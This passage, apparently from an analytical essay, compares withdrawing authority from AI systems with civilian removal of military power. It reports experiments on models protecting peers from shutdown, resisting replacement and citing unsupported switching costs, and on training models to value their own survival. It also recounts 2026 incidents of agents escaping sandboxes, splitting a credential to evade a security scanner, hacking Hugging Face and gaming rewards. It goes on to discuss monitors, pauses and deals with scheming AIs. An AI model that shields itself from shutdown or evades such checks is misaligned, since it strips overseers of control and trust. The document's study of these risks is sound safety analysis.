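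A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed in five of these models that a better relationship generally led to more protection, though some of its rates differed considerably from the original study's. When it replaced the AI agent with a human employee facing dismissal, the four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI, so the behaviour looks more like misplaced loyalty to colleagues than solidarity among machines. The behaviour would still hinder an overseer who wanted to shut an agent down.

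The replication also mentions a real incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had set up a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves outside a test of loyalty, though nothing in the account suggests that they were resisting a loss of authority.

Copies of one model may cooperate more easily than officers do. Pakistan's corps commanders hesitated in 1999 partly because none knew what the others would do. Identical copies are likely to respond similarly to the same situation, so they could act together without agreeing to first. Models from different developers may be less united. In tests by Migliarini and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but accepted replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5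 in only 27%.

### How AI systems differ from armies

Overseers can copy an AI system and examine it before they withdraw any of its authority. Sharif had one chance to dismiss Musharraf and could only guess how the corps commanders would respond. A developer can run thousands of simulated rollbacks on copies of a model, and because the copies are alike, the results should provide evidence about all of them. This is a large advantage, even though models may behave differently when a rollback looks like a test.

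AI systems also have no careers or pensions and, unlike the soldiers in the formal model, no income to lose. They do not face prison either, so they lack most of the personal motives that mattered for Musharraf and perhaps Min Aung Hlaing. Any stake in keeping their authority would have to come from goals they acquired in training, or from a task they could not finish without it.

Further training can change those goals. Kutasov and colleagues reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs behaving well. In another experiment, training on examples in which an AI declined to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehavior across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for declining lowered it to about 3%.

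Training can also give a model a stake in its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving. An automated judge scored how strongly the models argued or acted for their own preservation in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The effect was strongest after training on rewritten answers that gave concrete reasons, such as unfinished work and lost context. Developers can therefore add or remove such a stake, perhaps by accident.

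A dismissed general usually keeps his grievances, but a rollback that includes retraining could remove an AI system's reason to resist along with its authority. A system that cares about its present goals, though, has more reason to resist retraining than the loss of a permission, because after retraining it might no longer pursue those goals at all. The judges that mislabelled transcripts seem to have been reacting to a threat of this kind. Retraining may therefore make a system safer afterwards but give it more reason to resist beforehand, just as rival security forces may protect a ruler once they exist but provoke officers while he is creating them.

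### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People could also lose control even if none of the five conditions holds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI, without any system trying to gain power.

They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Voters and consumers can influence them deliberately, but the need for human labour matters too. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. Governments that raised most of their revenue from AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens.

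Competition would drive the process. A firm that insisted on close human oversight might lose business to one that did not. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take over, which would make the switch to AI more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose their say over the economy, from a worse one in which they cannot afford basic needs.

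Pakistan since 2008 is a partial parallel, because its army has gained formal powers without a coup while civilians have stayed in office. But Pakistan's generals wanted those powers, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how humans could lose influence without anyone wanting that outcome. Looking for signs of ambition in AI systems would therefore not reveal the danger.

The argument has its own weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted, that AI will replace people in nearly every important role, and that people who notice their influence shrinking will fail to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer the last point by arguing that the pressures reinforce each other, since firms that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

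### The people and firms that depend on the system

Resistance is therefore more likely to come from the people and firms that rely on AI systems than from the systems themselves. A firm that has built its business around a system has a lasting stake in keeping it and expects to lose money without it. The firm can also lobby, go to court or threaten to move abroad, even if the system has no goals of its own. Staff may no longer know how to do the work, and customers may complain if the service gets worse.

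Armies also relied on others to defend their powers, as Chile's did on right-wing senators and Thailand's on judges. These allies had their own reasons to act. Firms that depend on AI would probably be more like these allies than like the officers, and they could legally delay a rollback for years.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how often firms have blocked such a step. But their argument assumes much less than Goldstein's. Firms are known to defend their profits, whereas the experiments leave it unclear whether current models have lasting goals.

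Human and AI resistance could also reinforce each other. Managers who are reluctant to replace a system may ask that system whether to replace it. In the tests by Migliarini and colleagues, many models answered that question by citing switching costs for which they had no evidence, and a manager looking for a reason to keep the system might not check those claims.

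## Withdrawing authority from AI systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took permissions away from their own models several times and later gave many of them back. This was fairly easy because nothing outside the companies depended on the work they stopped. Withdrawing permissions is harder once a system can interfere with the process or other people rely on the system, and the precautions that might help then all have drawbacks.

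### What the developers stopped and restarted

OpenAI disclosed the first of its pauses on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff had been testing a model that could work alone for days, and it had begun to get around restrictions. In one task, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then posted the results on GitHub, a public website, as the benchmark's instructions asked. In another task, it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

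OpenAI paused internal use of the model but did not say who had ordered the pause. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work. When staff replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. OpenAI then restored limited access.

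OpenAI halted work more widely in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. It admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work had brought great cost and delay. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller ones in September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs before the attack, so it could have acted sooner.

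In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to need further pauses. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then OpenAI had cut off internet access and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of the new environment. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier that year. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production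 safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic paused some of its work after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also stopped training for several weeks in higher-risk environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. In February Anthropic had also discarded three days of training and returned a model to a version saved before it learned to game its rewards, an option governments do not have with armies.

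The companies made all these decisions themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. But *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) noted that nothing guaranteed they would.

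The developers could still stop any run they chose, so these pauses do not test whether authority can be withdrawn from an entrenched system. The models evaded restrictions on particular tasks, but none of these accounts describes a model trying to prevent a pause.

### Weaken the means of resistance first

Sharif announced Musharraf's dismissal while Musharraf's allies still commanded the troops around the capital. Someone withdrawing authority from an AI system should reverse that order. Engineers would first remove its passwords, its internet access and any control over the software that enforces its limits, then take away its authority, and announce the change afterwards. OpenAI took some of these technical steps in August, when it reduced standing privileges and isolated risky work from the internet.

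An AI system might act before its authority is withdrawn, like officers who see that a coup is about to become harder, but only if it learns of the change in time. It probably would learn in time if it helped maintain the software that the engineers were changing. Having a different model maintain that software may not solve the problem, since Potter and colleagues found that models sometimes protect one another from shutdown. OpenAI nevertheless expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

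Secrecy may reduce trust in the developer. Customers who learn about a rollback only after it happens cannot prepare for it, and may resist the next one. Future models may also learn from published accounts how developers treated earlier models, which could make later promises less believable. A developer could limit the loss of trust by publishing a rule that it may cut access without notice, and keeping only the date secret.

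### Let the system object, but not block

An AI system that is about to lose a power could have a formal way to object, like the option to decline that reduced wrong answers in Lynch and colleagues' tests. A person would read its objections, and some would be useful because the system may have information about a danger that its overseers have missed. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks is slightly similar because it can pause a session and let the user decide whether to continue, but it doesn't give the model a say.

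A right to object can become a veto, much as the advice of Turkey's National Security Council gained force between 1961 and 1982. With an AI system, this could happen without any change in the rules. If staff expect to be blamed whenever they overrule the system and something goes wrong, they will soon stop overruling it. Thousands of copies of the system could also file more objections than anyone could read.

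The simplest protection is to let a rollback of an AI system's authority go ahead whether or not anyone has answered the system's objection. However, a system whose objections never succeed has little reason to keep using the channel provided for them. Overseers should therefore sometimes change their minds when an objection is sound, but they should not reward disruption. Chile's ministers made that mistake in 1990.

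### Withdraw authority before people depend on the system

OpenAI's research staff came to rely on AI agents within months. The agents worked fewer total hours than the staff before June 2026 but about three times as many by mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Fewer researchers attended sessions where colleagues helped them fix experiments, and one team stopped holding the sessions. People still set research priorities and decided whether to pause a system, but if OpenAI withdrew the agents, it would have to rebuild some of the help that colleagues used to give each other.

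Withdrawing a single model is much easier. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, an upcoming model with strong hacking skills. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop. A good substitute makes a model easy to withdraw, but it doesn't reduce the company's dependence on AI as a whole.

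Another approach is to limit a system before anyone relies on it. The obvious objection is that this gives up benefits before any visible harm justifies the loss. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to competition and pressure from investors.

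The rule is also hard to check. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator on Tech Trenches points out that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic decides what counts. Still, a company can keep a rule like this without retraining staff or finding a replacement, which would be much harder after a year of unrestricted use.

### Keep the interval short

Advance notice gives an AI system time to act, and it may not need much. Under OpenAI's August rules, the target is an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The whole process could take an hour, the time the long-horizon model needed to find a hole in its sandbox. Anthropic's monitor for test environments blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and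 alerts a person. Automatic stops are faster, but they also interrupt legitimate work.

The case for giving notice is stronger when a rollback is planned. A hospital that loses a scheduling system overnight may have nobody who can do the scheduling. Removing one permission at a time gives people longer to adjust and the system less reason to resist each step. But if the system can predict the remaining steps, the first one gives it early warning of the last. Organisations that regularly practise working without the system could avoid much of this problem, because their staff would need less warning.

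### Promises to AI systems

Precautions like these lower an AI system's chance of resisting successfully, while a credible promise would give it less reason to try. For example, a developer might promise a system resources for its own project if it gives up a power peacefully. This could work only if the system wanted the resources and believed the developer would provide them.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose making such promises believable by giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A system could then take a developer to court for breaking an agreement. Salib and Goldstein also expect regular trade to give both sides more to lose from a conflict. But people would still control the courts and legislatures, and could repeal these rights once they found them inconvenient. Legal rights therefore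 reduce the commitment problem only if AI systems trust the institutions that enforce them.

Critics also fear that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a shutdown procedure for AI systems with rights could be at least as safe and practical as one for systems the law treats as objects. Much would depend on whether the system was shut down immediately and the hearing held afterwards, because a hearing before shutdown would warn the system and give it time to act.

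Private deals would not need new laws. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. They suggest paying these systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. A system strong enough to seize power would probably refuse, but a weaker one might have no better option.

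An independent foundation could hold the payment, so that the system would have to trust the foundation's trustees instead of the company. The trustees might still break their word, and without legal rights the system would have to rely on a person or a regulator to sue them. Developers' public promises give the system some reason for doubt, since Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "no hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

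It is also unclear what an AI system would want as payment, a question Transformer raises in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy*. A system with no lasting goals has no use for a deal, while one that has them might claim to be misaligned just to collect the money. One commenter on the proposal accepts that a confession alone would not convince sceptics, and suggests paying something for it but more for strong evidence.

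The same commenter thinks that deals could require offering AI systems very little. A system that cares much more about its first small share of resources than about later ones might settle for a tiny fraction of what AI could eventually produce. It would be much harder to satisfy a system that values each additional unit of resources equally. Trust would also reduce how much a system needs to be offered, as it did for the soldiers in the formal model.

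Some deals may be possible only early on. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes the general point that some bargains depend on neither side knowing the outcome. A system that is unsure whether it could defeat a rollback might accept compensation for losing a power. Once it knew it would win, it would want more, and a developer certain of winning would have little reason to offer compensation. This favours negotiating while a system is weak, but that is also when developers are least likely to think they need a deal.

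### A logistics system under three schedules

Suppose an army uses an AI system to check 1,000 supply orders a day. The system can block any order, and officers cannot overrule it. It blocks 20 orders a day. Fifteen of these would have caused harm, for example by sending the wrong ammunition, and the other five were sound. The army wants people to make these decisions again, but its staff can check only 200 orders a day. Training enough staff to check all 1,000 will take 60 days.

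The army could give 60 days' notice and remove the AI system's veto when the training is complete. It could remove the veto overnight and train its staff afterwards. Or it could start by turning each block into a hold that lapses after four hours unless an officer confirms it. The army would then remove the system's power to hold supplies, one type at a time, as staff became ready to check each type.

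| Schedule | Orders still subject to the veto after the system could know | Harmful orders filled over 60 days | Sound orders blocked over 60 days | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days' notice | 60,000 | 0 | 300 | Easy to cancel before the deadline |
| Overnight removal | 0 | About 360 | 0 | Quick, but may follow a supply failure |
| Temporary holds first | 0, though the system can still delay orders | 0 | 0, though some arrive up to four hours late | One type of supply at a time |

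The figures assume that people correctly judge every order they check and that the system keeps working normally. The figure of 360 harmful orders is based on the pace of training. If the number of daily checks rises steadily from 200 to 1,000, staff check 600 orders a day on average and miss 40% of the 15 daily harmful orders, or six a day.

The third schedule does best because officers at first have only 20 holds a day to review, well within their capacity. If the system stopped flagging harmful orders, staff could check as many orders as possible at random, and the army would be no worse off than after overnight removal. If the system held all 1,000 orders, most would go through four hours late. The delay might not matter for uniforms, but it could be disastrous for ammunition during a battle.

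This schedule also depends on whether engineers can install the temporary holds before the system can interfere. If the system maintains the ordering software, the work might take weeks and warn it as much as a public announcement would. Officers might also start confirming every hold without reading it, which would restore the veto in practice. The army could check for this by counting the holds officers release, which should be about five a day at first.

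If commanders are confident that the system will not resist, giving notice may be better than removing the veto overnight. The choice would then depend on whether blocking 300 sound orders does more damage than filling 360 harmful ones. Engineers could restore the veto in minutes, but restoring it after a serious shortage would show everyone that the army could not manage without the system, and a second attempt to remove it would be harder.
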